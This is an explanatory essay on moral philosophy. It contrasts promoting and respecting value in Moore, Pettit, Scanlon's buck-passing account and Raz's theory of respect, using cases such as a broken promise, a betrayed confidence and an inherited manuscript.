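# Respecting Value and Promoting Value in Scanlon, Raz and Anderson

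## What does it mean to promote a value, and what is the alternative?

To promote a value is to act so that there is more of it in the world. Someone who promotes knowledge might fund a school, translate a textbook or run experiments. For the purpose of promoting knowledge, it doesn't matter who gains it or how, as long as the total increases. The alternative is to respect a value, which means treating the things that have it as their value requires, above all by acknowledging that value and not destroying them, whether or not this increases the total. A historian who refuses to forge a document respects historical truth, even if the forgery would have drawn thousands of people into the archives and left the public better informed overall.

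The dispute is about whether the historian's refusal is a response to value in its own right. On one long-standing view, a value gives people reason only to increase or preserve it, so a refusal like the historian's is not such a response and needs some other justification, such as a moral rule against deceit. T. M. Scanlon, Joseph Raz and Elizabeth Anderson all reject that view in books that appeared between 1993 and 2001.

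### The teleological view of value

Scanlon calls the view "teleological", from the Greek *telos*, an end or goal. In *Value and Friendship*, Hurka (2006) defends it against one of Scanlon's arguments, though he allows that it may well be false. He divides it into two claims. The first is that only states of affairs have value. The second is that the only response value demands is to promote it, which means bringing it into existence and keeping it in existence.

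A bearer of value is the thing that has the value. It can be a person, an object, a relationship or a state of affairs. A state of affairs is a way things are or could be, for example that Ana and Ben are friends. According to the teleological view, someone who calls Ana or a painting valuable is speaking loosely. What is good, strictly, is that Ana exists and her life goes well, or that people see the painting and enjoy it.

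Ordinary speech gives some support to the view that value belongs primarily to states of affairs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* points out that when people call something good outright, they often use a clause that describes a state of affairs, as in "it is good that you came" or "it would be better if you stayed." But people also call pleasure and knowledge good. Philosophers still disagree about whether states of affairs or things like pleasure have value in the first instance, and grammar probably won't settle the question.

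The two claims are separate, though the first makes the second seem natural. Apart from being glad or sorry about a state of affairs, people can do little except ensure that it obtains or that it doesn't. For example, nobody can be loyal to the fact that two people are friends, or apologise to it. If people, paintings and friendships can also be bearers of value, many more responses are possible.

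The value at issue here is final value, the value a thing has for its own sake and not as a means to something else. Money is good for what it buys, and much of what it buys is good only for what it leads to, but the chain has to stop at something worth having for itself. Moore and Hurka call this value "intrinsic", but some philosophers keep that word for value that depends only on a thing's own properties. In their sense, a letter might have final value that isn't intrinsic, because it matters for its own sake partly because of who wrote it.

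### Moore and the most good in the universe

The classic statement of an ethics of promoting value is G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903). Moore distinguishes what is good from what one ought to do, and holds that the second depends entirely on the first. The chapter *Ethics in Relation to Conduct* defines a duty as the act that "will cause more good to exist in the Universe than any possible alternative". An act is merely permissible if it causes no less good than any alternative would.

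He argues for the definition by elimination. To call an act my duty is to say that it is unique in respect of value. It can't be the only valuable thing there is, because there are many dutiful acts and this couldn't be true of each of them. For the same reason, it can't be more valuable in itself than anything else. So it must be unique in that the whole world will be better if I do it than if I do anything else open to me. The act's own value and the value of its effects count towards that total in the same way, so even an act that is splendid in itself is not a duty if its effects are bad enough.

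Moore accepted the consequences of this view. He thought the old motto that justice should be done though the heavens fall was defensible only if the universe gains more from the justice than it loses with the heavens. On his view, the rule against murder, read strictly, becomes the claim that murder will never cause as much good as refraining from it. But the elimination argument depends on its first step, which treats "this is my duty" as a claim about how the act ranks in value. Someone who thinks that I must keep my word because I gave it will reject that step.

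Moore soon gave up part of the position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), Bertrand Russell pointed out in 1904 that if "ought" just means "will produce the most good", then "one ought to do what will produce the most good" is a tautology, which it plainly isn't. Moore accepted this. In *Ethics* (1912) he kept the principle but treated it as a substantive truth, and he conceded that people who deny it are not contradicting themselves. The principle therefore needs a defence, and Moore offered little beyond his view that it is self-evident.

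He was not a hedonist, someone who holds that pleasure is the only good. He thought personal affection and the enjoyment of beauty were by far the greatest goods, and that pleasure on its own was a minor good at most. But he assumed that we should respond to affection and beauty as we would to pleasure, by bringing about more of them.

Scanlon (2023), in *Understanding Good of a Kind and Good for in Terms of Reasons*, offers two guesses about why the teleological view, on which value is to be promoted, seemed so obvious. The first is that philosophers such as Moore discussed goodness in order to explain right action, which they took to be a matter of results, and so they considered only the goodness that actions can produce. The second is the influence of hedonism. If pleasure is the only thing good in itself, then our basic relation to the good is that we can have or produce more or less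 of it, and philosophers who gave up hedonism may have kept this view of how we relate to the good. Hurka reports that Scanlon grants the teleological view some plausibility for pleasure and pain. Hills (2008), in *Value, reason and hedonism*, argues that there is reason to doubt it even there.

### Value and right action

Moore's theory is a form of consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome. The teleological view of value is broader than consequentialism, though the two are easily confused. Hurka gives two ways to hold the teleological view without being a consequentialist of Moore's kind.

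First, a teleologist can allow that value is agent-relative, that is, that it varies with who is acting or judging. A mother may hold that her daughter's recovery is better, from her own point of view, than the recovery of a stranger's child. If all she takes this value to call for is bringing the recovery about, she is still a promoter. An egoist who seeks only his own good is one too. Moore would have none of this: a thing is good absolutely or it is not good at all, and to speak of a state as good from one point of view and not from another made no more sense to him than to speak of an object as square from one point of view and not from another. But that was Moore's own further commitment. (Usage varies here. Some recent writers call any theory that ties rightness to promoting a good consequentialist, agent-relative goods included. Pettit (2024), in *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*,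 keeps the word for theories on which the good is the same for everybody.)

Second, a teleologist about value can accept moral constraints, which are restrictions on what one may do even for the sake of a better result. In the standard example, given in the handbook chapter *Deontology*, I can stop you from killing two innocent people only by killing one innocent person myself. If killing is bad and outcomes are all that matter, I should kill the one. Many people think I must not. The teleologist can agree with them, as long as she doesn't base the constraint on value. She might derive it from a principle that nobody could reasonably reject, or just take it as basic.

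The teleologist can't derive the constraint against killing one person to save five from the value of the victim's life, as some opponents of consequentialism do. As Hurka describes their position in *Value Theory*, the value of life grounds both a duty to preserve it and a separate, stronger duty not to destroy it, and the second duty forbids killing one person even to save five. On this account, life is a good to respect as well as to bring about. Two people can therefore agree that it is wrong to kill the one, and both refuse to do it, while disagreeing about the value of life. This makes the teleological view harder to refute than it first looks, because a teleologist may already believe that killing one to save five is wrong.

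### One promise against five

Philip Pettit, a leading defender of consequentialism, favours promotion but gives the clearest statement of the alternative. Pettit (1991), *Consequentialism*, contrasts promoting a value with honouring it. To promote a value is to ensure that there is as much of it as possible overall, even if this means failing to exhibit it oneself. Someone who honours a value exhibits it in their own conduct and relationships, even if the world as a whole then contains less of it. Pettit (2000), *Non-Consequentialism and Universalizability*, replaces "honouring" with "instantiating", which expresses his meaning more exactly.

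Promises make a good test. Suppose Maria has promised her brother that she will spend Saturday helping him paint his kitchen. Five of her teammates have each promised to help a different person move house that day. She learns that all five mean to drop out, but she knows they would go if she spent the day knocking on their doors and driving them round. The six promises matter equally to the people who received them, and what she does won't affect anyone's later trust in promises. We can also set aside any good that comes of the painting and the moving, so that keeping promises is the only value to consider.

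Suppose Maria has promised to help her brother paint his kitchen, but five other promises will be kept only if she breaks hers. If she promotes promise-keeping, she breaks her promise, because five promises kept and one broken is a better result than one kept and five broken. If she honours promise-keeping instead, she helps her brother paint.

The promoter thinks the total is what counts, whoever contributes to it. If it is bad when people break promises, it is just as bad when a teammate does it as when Maria does. If Maria keeps her own promise when that means five others will be broken, she seems to be concerned with her own record. *Deontology* gives a numerical example. Suppose that if I produce ten units of good, you will produce none, but if I produce five, you will produce six. The promoter tells me to produce five, because the total is then eleven instead of ten.

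The honourer starts from the brother, who has a claim on Maria because she made her promise to him. The five strangers with their boxes have claims too, but against her teammates. *Deontology* offers a parallel case. If I have promised Jane my help, and can't help both her and John, I ought to help Jane even though John would benefit more. Maria may also care that people in general keep their word, and might phone her teammates while she paints to urge them to keep theirs. But she does not think this wider concern entitles her to break her promise to the brother.

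Her promise gives her a pro tanto reason, which counts in favour of an act but can be outweighed by other considerations. If a neighbour had a heart attack, she would stop painting the kitchen and help. She denies only that five promises elsewhere outweigh hers just because there are more of them.

Promoters can make their view less alarming in two ways. They can argue that people who calculate over every promise do worse in the long run than people who simply keep their promises. Moore himself urged adherence to such rules even against strong evidence that breaking one would do more good. They can also count the breaking of a promise as a bad consequence of the act, as Pettit does in his 2024 paper. Both points help with everyday cases but not much with Maria's, because her case excludes long-run effects and because, if broken promises count as bad outcomes, there are five of them to weigh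 against one. Liberman (2020), in *Consequentialism and Promises*, calls the apparent failure to account for strict promissory obligation a perennial worry about consequentialist theories.

Pettit argues that honouring has its own difficulty. Suppose Maria judges that it is right for her to keep her promise. Unless she thinks she is special, she must judge that it is right for anyone in such a position to keep theirs. But according to Pettit, judging an act right means accepting that there is a reason to prefer that it happen. So Maria has reason to prefer that all six people keep their promises. She can't have all six, and if she keeps her own promise, the other five won't keep theirs. A defender of honouring therefore has to explain what justifies Maria in putting her own promise first.

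Pettit thinks the best way out is to treat "right" as working like "prudent". The fact that a choice would be prudent for you gives me no reason to want you to make it. Likewise, the rightness of the teammates' keeping their word would give Maria no reason to prefer that they do. Pettit considers this a substantial problem but does not say it rules the view out entirely. It fits poorly with the fact that most people who keep their promises also mind when others break theirs. Still, the view is not contradictory, and people have lived by both responses. Pettit's own example is pacifism. The Quakers would not take part in violence, whatever the consequences, while Bertrand Russell wanted as little violence in the world as possible. Both opposed the First World War, but they disagreed over the Second.

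Honouring in Pettit's sense is close to respecting, but not quite the same. He is thinking of patterns that a person can exhibit in her own life, such as keeping promises or avoiding violence. He also mentions saving uninhabited wildernesses as a goal that a consequentialist might adopt, and it is hard to say how a person could exhibit an uninhabited wilderness in her own life. She can still respect a wilderness by leaving it alone. Respect is directed at the thing that has the value, so it can apply to objects and places as well as conduct.

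### What Scanlon, Raz and Anderson share

Anderson in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), Scanlon in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) and Raz in *Value, Respect, and Attachment* (2001) all deny both halves of the teleological view. They hold that people, objects and relationships can have value, and that different valuable things call for different responses. None of them thinks promotion is always a mistake. Someone who values friendship has reason to make new friends, and someone who values science has reason to want more of it done. But they also have reason to stand by a friend they already have, or to admire the proof of a theorem that nobody will need to prove again.

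An attitude is fitting when its object merits it, as a brave act merits admiration. An attitude can be useful without being fitting. If a rich patron pays me to admire his piano playing, I have a reason to try, but my admiration would not be fitting, because the payment does not make his playing any better. Many of the responses that promotion leaves out are attitudes that can be fitting, or acts that express them, and it makes little sense to ask how much good admiration must produce to be fitting.

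From here their arguments diverge. Scanlon begins by asking what it is for a thing to be valuable, and answers that it is to have other properties that give people reasons to respond to it in various ways. Raz separates the respect that everyone owes to whatever is valuable from the engagement that is open to those who choose it. Anderson starts from rational action, which she understands as action that adequately expresses the ways we care about people and things. They do not all accept one another's premises. In a 2023 paper written for a conference in tribute to Raz, Scanlon sides with him against the idea that we must promote the greatest possible value, but most of the paper is about Raz's criticisms of Scanlon's own account of what value is.

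## What does Scanlon say it is for something to be valuable?

Moore and Scanlon agree that good things are good because of their other features. A holiday resort may be good because it is pleasant, and a medical discovery because it helps us understand the causes of cancer. They disagree about what gives anyone a reason to visit the resort or fund similar research. On the view that Scanlon attributes to Moore, the resort's pleasantness gives it the further property of being valuable, and that property provides the reason. In *What We Owe to Each Other*, Scanlon replies that the reason to visit the resort is simply that it is pleasant.

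He calls this the buck-passing account of value, because value passes the job of supplying reasons on to the features that make a thing valuable. Väyrynen, in *Resisting the Buck-Passing Account of Value*, separates two claims in it:

- The negative claim is that a thing's being valuable is not itself a reason to respond to it favourably.
- The positive claim is that to be valuable just is to have other properties that give people reasons for favourable responses, such as admiring the thing, protecting it, choosing it or recommending it.

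Scanlon describes value as a "purely formal, higher-order" property, meaning one that a thing has by having other properties. Similarly, a car has the property of having something wrong with it because, say, its brakes are worn, and the worn brakes are the reason not to drive it. If a mechanic tells you only that something is wrong with the car, you learn that there is a reason not to drive it, but not what the reason is.

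Suikkanen, in *Buck-Passing Accounts of Value*, traces views of this kind back to Kant and lists Anderson among the recent philosophers who hold something similar. Scanlon started from Paul Ziff and John Rawls. Rawls thought that a good thing of a given kind is one that has the properties it is rational to want in things of that kind, given what people use them for. A good hammer, for example, has the right weight and balance and a smooth handle that won't cause blisters. Someone with nails to drive has reason to choose the hammer because of these properties, and the fact that it is a good hammer gives her no extra reason.

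### How far the examples take him

Scanlon supports the account partly with examples like these. Suikkanen adds that the resort has a quiet hotel, clean and sandy beaches, warm weather and well-known restaurants. After such a list, it makes little sense to say that one should also value the resort because it is good. Scanlon also points out how much good things differ from one another. If value itself supplied the reason in every case, they would all have to share a single reason-giving property, and he doesn't see one.

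Väyrynen thinks that neither argument establishes the positive claim. Someone can agree that pleasantness is the reason to visit the resort, and that every valuable thing has some reason-giving feature, and still hold that value is a distinct property that happens to give no reasons. A buck-passer also need not believe that different good things have different reason-giving features. If hedonism were true, all good things would share a single reason-giving feature, and the buck-passing account could still be true.

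The positive claim doesn't establish the negative one either. Suppose a friend whose taste I trust tells me that a novel is good but won't say why, for fear of spoiling it. On the positive claim, I have learned that the novel has features that give me reason to read it. The fact that it has such features might be only evidence of a reason to read it, or it might be a real reason that derives from the novel's other features. Väyrynen points out that the positive claim is compatible with both possibilities, and concludes that buck-passers should define their view by the positive claim alone. This seems right, and Scanlon later moved partway toward this position.

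Suikkanen describes a more general attraction of the buck-passing account. If value is a simple property of its own unique kind, it is hard to say anything informative about it. If it is a natural property, such as making people happy, it seems to lose its connection with what anyone ought to do. Buck-passers avoid both problems, and they can also explain why learning all the natural facts about a thing leaves open whether it is good. Even if coffee made everyone happy, one would still have to judge whether making people happy is a reason to value something. But Suikkanen adds that this only moves the difficulty, because it is just as much an open question whether a given natural fact is a reason, and the buck-passing account doesn't explain why.

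### Courage, loyalty and a present for a carpenter

The examples in Scanlon's book suggest that reasons come from natural properties, which we can describe without evaluating anything. Baysan's *Evaluative properties and their non causal powers* quotes Scanlon's claim in the book that natural properties "provide a complete explanation of the reasons we have" for responding to good things. Critics, including R. Jay Wallace, objected that this was too narrow. Wallace argued that when we call a resort pleasant, we are already saying something favourable about what it is like to stay there.

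Scanlon accepted the objection in 2002 and builds it into the 2023 paper. The injustice of a practice can be a reason to change it, even though injustice is a normative property, one that concerns how people ought to act. Scanlon says he could hardly have held otherwise, since in his own moral theory, the fact that others could reasonably reject any principle permitting an act is a strong reason against the act. His considered view is that the general property of goodness passes the buck, while more specific normative properties may be reasons. He still thinks these specific properties can be understood in terms of reasons.

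He then compares two virtues. A courageous person responds correctly to the considerations for and against taking a risk. A firefighter who enters a burning house does so because there is a child upstairs, not because entering is courageous. So in the central cases, courage fits the buck-passing account, since its value is not the agent's reason for acting. But the value of courage can be a reason to honour the firefighter, to be ashamed of one's own cowardice, or to bring up one's children to be brave.

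Loyalty, like courage, involves striking the right balance between reasons, since loyalty to a friend or a party sometimes has to give way to justice. But with loyalty, some of the reasons being balanced are themselves reasons of loyalty, that is, reasons a person has to stay true to someone who stands in a certain relation to her. Someone who keeps a friend's secret out of loyalty, at some risk to herself, does so because this person is her friend, not merely because it would be good for this person to benefit. Scanlon concludes that there are distinctive reasons of loyalty but no distinctive reasons of courage.

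Even with a hammer, the reason to choose it can be either its particular properties or the fact that it is good. A carpenter chooses it for its weight and balance. Her friend, who is looking for a birthday present for her, won't use the hammer himself. He needs something she has reason to want, so the fact that it is a good hammer is the right sort of reason for him to buy it.

Scanlon finds the same pattern in what is good for a person, which he understands as whatever she has reason to want because of how it affects her life. If a holiday would be good for me, then I have reasons to take it, such as that I would enjoy it. Counting its being good for me as a further reason would count those reasons twice. But for someone who cares about me, the fact that it would be good for me can be a reason to help me go. Scanlon acknowledges that this departs from his broad claim that facts about goodness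 are never reasons. He keeps the positive claim and his original objection to Moore, that a single abstract property of goodness, common to every good thing, seemed unlikely to be what gives us reasons.

Väyrynen's main objection is that this revision seems to need a line between specific value properties, which can be reasons, and general ones, which can't. Generality comes in degrees, since beneficence is more general than kindness but more specific than virtue. The buck-passer wants a difference in kind, between properties that merely indicate that there are reasons and properties that provide them. The 2023 paper suggests a reply, though Scanlon doesn't offer it as one. In the hammer case, whether value passes the buck depends on how the chooser's reasons relate to the reasons that make the hammer a good one. Being a good hammer is a reason for the person buying a present but not for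 the carpenter. So Scanlon doesn't need to sort value properties into two groups. But he then seems to need an analysis in terms of reasons for every value property, including kindness and elegance, and Väyrynen argues against that more ambitious view too.

Scanlon says that the reason to go to a good play is that it is likely to provide an entertaining evening. Ulrike Heuer asks why being entertaining doesn't pass the buck in turn to the play's wit and complex characters. Scanlon answers that these are reasons to see a play only when, and because, they make for an entertaining evening, but an entertaining evening is worth having whether or not it makes the play a good one. This answer is plausible for someone who goes to the theatre to be entertained, but an avant-garde director might insist that audiences have more reason to want a play that disturbs them. Scanlon allows for this, and takes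 it to show that people who disagree about what makes a play good are disagreeing about what reasons there are to go to the theatre.

### The demon's hammers

The best-known difficulty for the positive claim is the wrong-kind-of-reason problem. In Väyrynen's version, an evil demon is determined to punish me unless I admire him for that determination. I then have an excellent reason to admire it, since doing so will spare me severe pain. If something is valuable when it has properties that give people reasons to admire it, the demon's determination seems to be valuable, but it clearly isn't. The rich patron who pays people to admire his piano playing raises the same problem.

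Derek Parfit proposed counting only "object-given" reasons, which come from the properties of the thing itself, and excluding "state-given" reasons, such as the benefits of admiring it. Scanlon agrees with Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen that this is only an approximate solution, because it is also a fact about the demon's determination that admiring it would save me from pain. The buck-passer has to specify which facts about the object count, and he can't do it by picking out the facts that make the object good, because goodness is what he set out to explain.

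On Scanlon's account, whether something is good of its kind depends on the interests that people have in things of that kind. If a demon who owns a tool company will torture me unless I buy his hammers, I have a powerful reason to choose them. But people want hammers for driving nails, and the threat doesn't make the demon's hammers any better at that. They may be good hammers for appeasing a demon, but that doesn't make them good hammers. The account also explains why "good pebble" sounds odd on its own but makes sense once we know that someone needs a pebble of a certain colour for an art project, or of a certain size for a counterweight.

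This works well for tools. Scanlon leaves open whether it works for other sorts of goodness, and he is less sure that it works for what is good for a person. He considers a case suggested by Richard Kraut, in which a man believes that he ought to suffer for his sins. If the man were right, he would have a reason to want his life to go badly, and suffering would seem to count as good for him. Scanlon replies that this would be a reason to comply with what morality demands, not one that depends on what the life is like for the person living it, but he admits that the distinction is less clear here than it is with hammers.

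Friendships and human lives, the most important cases for the dispute about promotion, are harder still. They have final value, and it would be strange to explain this by people's interest in human lives as a kind of thing, like their interest in hammers. Here a buck-passer probably has to add another restriction, for instance that a reason that depends on the consequences of holding an attitude is never relevant to whether its object merits the attitude. Scanlon regards his own answer as compatible with such proposals.

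Another objection, which Väyrynen credits to Jonathan Dancy, is that a reason is always a reason for someone, whereas a thing can apparently be good without reference to anyone. The obvious reply is that a good thing has properties that would give people reasons if there were people around. Krister Bykvist objects to this by imagining a world of happy egrets, creatures that have no beliefs, in which no believer ever exists. He thinks that to value a state of affairs one must believe that it obtains, and nobody could ever correctly believe that this one does. Yet it still seems good that the egrets are happy. Suikkanen replies that we can assess such a world from our own, by asking whether we have reason to hope that the actual world is like that rather than like one in which the egrets are miserable. It seems that we do, and if so, the buck-passer can say that the egrets' happiness is good.

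### Friendship, science and human life

Nothing in the account so far concerns how much of a good thing we should try to bring about. Scanlon's separate argument against the teleological view relies on particular values.

Scanlon's main example is friendship. He grants that someone who values friendship has reasons to keep up her friendships and make new ones, and that she may also encourage friendships between other people. These are all ways of promoting friendship. But he thinks her reasons are "first and foremost" to do what being a good friend involves, such as being loyal, caring about her friends' interests and spending time with them. He also thinks these reasons take priority when they conflict with reasons to promote friendship. We would not say that a person showed how much she valued friendship if she "betrayed a friend in order to make several new ones", or so that other people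 could have more friends.

For example, suppose Tom has told Nadia in confidence that he has lost his job. She is at a dinner where the guests barely know each other and can't find anything to say. Tom's story is funny as well as sad, and if she told it, the guests would start talking and two or three lasting friendships might begin. If friendship were only something to be promoted, the value of friendship itself would give Nadia a reason to betray Tom. Other considerations might outweigh that reason, but it would be hard to see what in the value of friendship could do so. On Scanlon's view, a person who understands the value of friendship will see that this value counts against telling the story.

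Scanlon claims that Nadia's reason to keep quiet comes from the value of friendship, and is the main thing that recognising this value involves. His argument depends on this claim because a teleologist can agree that she should keep quiet, but explain this by a constraint against breaking confidences that has nothing to do with value. Hurka replies that a teleologist can explain such cases by giving a person's own friends and current friendships extra weight from her point of view.

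Scientific inquiry is Scanlon's other main example. People who think it valuable have reason to want more of it, and may want the government to pay for it. Scientists who value it also have reason to do it well, by working on questions that matter and reporting their findings honestly. Non-scientists who value it still have reason to learn some of what scientists have discovered and to admire it. A physicist who spends an evening working through a hundred-year-old proof discovers nothing new, but she seems to be responding to the value of science as much as someone who donates to a laboratory. A promoter has an easier reply here than with friendship, though, because he can count the physicist's own understanding as a small increase in knowledge, and honest reporting as a means to a larger one. The example shows the variety of responses to a value more clearly than it shows any conflict between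 them, which is perhaps why Scanlon's argument relies more on friendship.

Scanlon holds that the value of human life calls mainly for respect. Someone who appreciates it sees reasons not to destroy human lives, to protect them and to want them to go well. He adds that many of the strongest of these reasons concern the person whose life it is rather than human life in the abstract. When a dying patient in great pain asks her doctors to stop treatment, for example, respect for her may count in favour of stopping, even though this shortens a human life.

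On Scanlon's view, a doctor's reasons to protect a life concern the patient in front of her. This may look like a kind of promotion, since on the teleological view we also have reason to keep good things in existence. A doctor who thinks that only states of affairs have value can care a great deal that people go on living. But if another life of equal worth would begin when her patient's ended, she would need a further premise, which Scanlon's view does not require, to explain why the exchange was a loss.

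### What respecting a value involves

"Respect" covers many things in this argument, from keeping a secret to not killing someone. Takada (高田, 2022), in *スキャンロンの価値の反目的論* ("Scanlon's anti-teleology of value"), observes that philosophers have not discussed respecting a value enough, and uses Scanlon's arguments to make the idea more precise. Takada distinguishes between forward-looking reasons and backward-looking reasons, which, roughly, concern what an act will bring about and what is already the case, respectively. Takada proposes that the values that call for respect are those partly constituted by backward-looking reasons, so that to oppose the teleological view is to hold that there are such values.

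The word "constitute" matters here because reasons of loyalty are part of what friendship is. Nadia's reason to keep Tom's secret, for example, is that he is her friend and told her in confidence. If nobody ever had reasons of this sort, people might still enjoy one another's company and do one another favours, but they wouldn't have friendships. So one can't first identify the value of friendship and then ask separately whether it gives any reasons besides reasons to promote it. The proposal fits well with what Scanlon says in 2023, when he ties reasons of loyalty to the relation between the people involved.

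The proposal also explains why respect so often leaves the total of a value unchanged. A backward-looking reason can be a reason to acknowledge what is already there, which need not produce anything. Human life fits the proposal less easily. I have no history with a stranger on a train, but I have strong reason not to push her off it. One could answer that my reason is backward-looking simply because she is already a living person. But then the term covers any reason that comes from what exists rather than from what an act would achieve. It would still distinguish respect from promotion, but it would no longer explain much about what respecting a person and being loyal to a friend have in common.

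### The shadow of hedonism

Friendship and human life plainly call for more than promotion. Scanlon guesses that so many philosophers thought otherwise because they kept hedonism's way of relating to the good after giving up hedonism. He calls this "the shadow of hedonism". Pleasure suits the teleological view unusually well because what matters about a pleasant experience is that someone has it, and when it ends, nothing remains to be loyal to or look after.

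Such an influence would explain why the teleological view spread, but it would not show that the view is false, since a bad theory can make a correct view popular. The argument against the view still depends on the cases of friendship and human life.

The diagnosis fits with his concession about pleasure and pain. If someone is in pain, there is reason to relieve it, and if an experience would be pleasant, there is usually reason to bring it about. In 2023 Scanlon narrows the concession a little by agreeing with Kraut that people have no reason to want some pleasures. If I care about a friend who is trying to give up gambling, the thrill he would get at a casino gives me no reason to take him there. Väyrynen goes further and denies that the pleasure people take in cruelty gives anyone reason to welcome the cruelty or the experience. These examples limit which pleasures give reasons, but they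 don't show that the remaining pleasures call for anything other than promotion.

Scanlon's view of a good life contains another reason to promote value, one unrelated to pleasure. He distinguishes "goal-based" reasons, which come from the worth of what one is trying to achieve, from "life-based" reasons, which come from the difference it would make to one's own life. A researcher looking for a cancer treatment should be moved by the lives it would save. If she works only to become the person who made the discovery, then on the view Scanlon takes over from Raz, success doesn't make her life better in the same way. Likewise, I can't be a good friend to someone purely to improve my life. But a person with no friends has a life-based reason to go out and meet people. He has no particular friend yet to be loyal to, so his reason comes from the difference that having some friendship would make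 to his life. Promotion therefore has a place even in Scanlon's account of friendship, especially before a particular relationship exists.

### Passing the buck and still promoting

Scanlon says he meant the buck-passing account as an alternative to the view that goodness is a reason-giving property that comes in amounts and that we should promote what has more of it. This conflates the question of whether value itself gives reasons with the separate question of whether all reasons connected with value are reasons to promote it.

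A hedonist can accept the buck-passing account. If asked why she should go to a concert, she says that she would enjoy it, and she doesn't cite the goodness of enjoyment as a further reason. She thinks that for an experience to be good is for it to have some property that gives people reason to bring it about, and that pleasantness is the only such property. She therefore accepts both the negative and the positive claim. She also holds that the only reasons anyone has to do anything are to produce pleasure and prevent pain. These views are consistent, and the buck-passing account doesn't commit her to being more loyal to her friends than Moore would have been.

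Scanlon comes close to saying so himself. He asks whether Donald Regan, who describes goodness as the most fundamental property of "to-be-promotedness", might be a buck-passer without knowing it. On this reading, Regan would only mean that to call a thing good is to say that its other features give us reason to promote it. Scanlon rejects the reading because Regan thinks that the goodness of what happens in other people's lives explains why we should care about it. On a buck-passing view, goodness couldn't explain this, because to call something good would only be to say that there is reason to care about it. But the reading Scanlon rejects is a coherent position, and someone who held it would be a buck-passer who thinks that what is good is to be promoted.

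One can also reject the buck-passing account without accepting the teleological view. Suikkanen points out that one could believe value is a distinct property that gives reasons and still think that some valuable things, such as long-lasting friendships, should be protected rather than maximised. Or one could hold that value is a distinct property that gives no reasons, and that our reasons to be loyal come from our friends. So even if Scanlon is right about friendship, this doesn't establish the buck-passing account. Nor does an objection to the account, such as the demon, support the teleological view.

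The buck-passing account explains value in terms of reasons for favourable responses and leaves open which responses these are. A buck-passer can therefore ask of each valuable thing whether it calls chiefly for respect, a question that would hardly make sense if "good" just meant "to be promoted". Scanlon calls his view pluralistic because there are many different reasons to respond to good things, and they can be reasons to admire, emulate, enjoy or preserve them as well as to produce them. He thinks this variety is easier to notice with the word "valuable" than with "good", which philosophers have usually connected only with promotion. Suikkanen gives the example that valuing classical music may require a disposition to listen to it with concentration, while valuing football involves something much less reflective.

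Väyrynen thinks this account may allow too wide a variety of responses. If valuable things share only the feature of giving reasons for some favourable response, then those responses need something in common, or "valuable" will cover unrelated things. He doubts that they have it. Even attraction to the object doesn't seem to be common to them all, since he says he can admire the neat way a jazz solo returns to its root chord while jazz leaves him unmoved. Suikkanen's discussion of valuing suggests a reply. Ways of valuing may resemble each other as members of a family do, with no single feature common to all. People who value something tend to want it when they lack it, cherish it when they have it and grieve when they lose it, and we seldom disagree about whether someone values a thing once we know enough about how she behaves. This doesn't define valuing, but it may be all a buck-passer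 needs, unless he also wants to add up the value of different things on a single scale.

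## What are Raz's reasons of respect?

Scanlon's account leaves open which responses we owe to a good thing and which are optional. Joseph Raz, a legal and moral philosopher who disagreed with Scanlon about buck-passing, addresses this question in a short book based on lectures he gave at Cambridge in 2000.

In *Value, Respect, and Attachment*, Raz distinguishes between respecting what is valuable and engaging with it. People engage with a valuable thing when they enjoy, use, make or take part in it in the way that suits it, for instance by listening closely to a symphony or playing a hard game of tennis. They have reason to engage with valuable things but generally do nothing wrong if they don't, whereas it is wrong for anyone not to respect what is valuable.

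### The novel in the drawer

In the book's fourth chapter, Raz arranges our responses to value in three stages:

1. acknowledging the thing's value in thought and speech
2. preserving the thing, or at least not destroying it
3. engaging with it

The first two stages make up respect.

Suppose Elena inherits her aunt's flat and finds the only manuscript of an unpublished novel there. Two friends who know a lot about fiction read it and tell her it is very good. But Elena likes detective stories, and she will never get past the first chapter of a six-hundred-page novel about a family of salt merchants.

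The first stage requires Elena to think of the novel in a way consistent with its value whenever she thinks of it. She would go wrong if she told her cousins it was rubbish just because it bored her, or if she despised her aunt for spending so many evenings on it. But she doesn't have to admire the novel, pretend that it didn't bore her, or think about it often.

The second stage matters when Elena has to empty the flat by Friday. She has reason not to throw the manuscript into the skip, and she could easily give it to a library or a cousin. The reason is pro tanto, so if the building catches fire she should leave the manuscript and run. The reason also depends on what has the value. If the novel had sold twenty thousand copies and Elena owned one, throwing hers away would destroy a paperback but not the novel.

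Keeping an object intact does not always preserve its value. Harcourt (2002), in a review of *Value, Respect, and Attachment*, imagines a construction company that proposes to move a church a short distance to make room for a road. People are understandably outraged, because part of what they value is that the church stands where it has always stood. Harcourt uses the case to test Raz's claim that values are universal, but it also illustrates how the company could keep the whole building intact and still destroy something that people had reason to preserve.

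Destroying a valuable thing isn't always disrespectful, either. Eating a ripe peach destroys it, but eating is how people engage with peaches. So the second stage has to rule out destroying things in ways that don't suit their value, and we can't identify those ways without knowing what engaging with the thing would involve.

Elena's cousin Paulo loves family sagas. He reads the manuscript twice, argues with his wife about the ending and starts translating it. Paulo is engaging with the novel and Elena isn't, but she has done nothing wrong.

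### Why respect is obligatory and engagement optional

In earlier work, Raz held that there is only one kind of reason for action. On this view, a reason makes an option eligible, meaning that it would make sense to choose it. An action is required only when the reasons for it defeat the reasons for every alternative. People are often free to choose, because many valuable options are incommensurate, which means that none is better than the others and they aren't equally good either. Someone deciding between a life in music and a life in medicine, for example, may find that the reasons don't require either one.

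Raz came to think that this account didn't explain when it is wrong to ignore a reason. Suppose that seeing the new Tarantino film is the best thing I could do this evening. If I stay at home, I may be lazy or weak-willed, but I haven't acted wrongly. So a reason can defeat all competing reasons without being wrong to ignore. Raz offers his discussion of respect as the beginning of the missing explanation.

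Part of the explanation is that reasons to engage depend on a person's tastes, goals and attachments. Nobody could read every good novel, learn the violin, climb mountains and raise a family. Respect requires much less. Elena can respect her aunt's novel, the violin and a mountain range at the same time, mostly by leaving them alone.

But something isn't obligatory just because it's easy. A better explanation is that respect keeps a valuable thing available to anyone who might engage with it. Paulo can still read the novel if Elena leaves it unread, but no one can if she throws it away. This also explains why it seems less serious for a poet to burn a draft she would never have shown to anyone.

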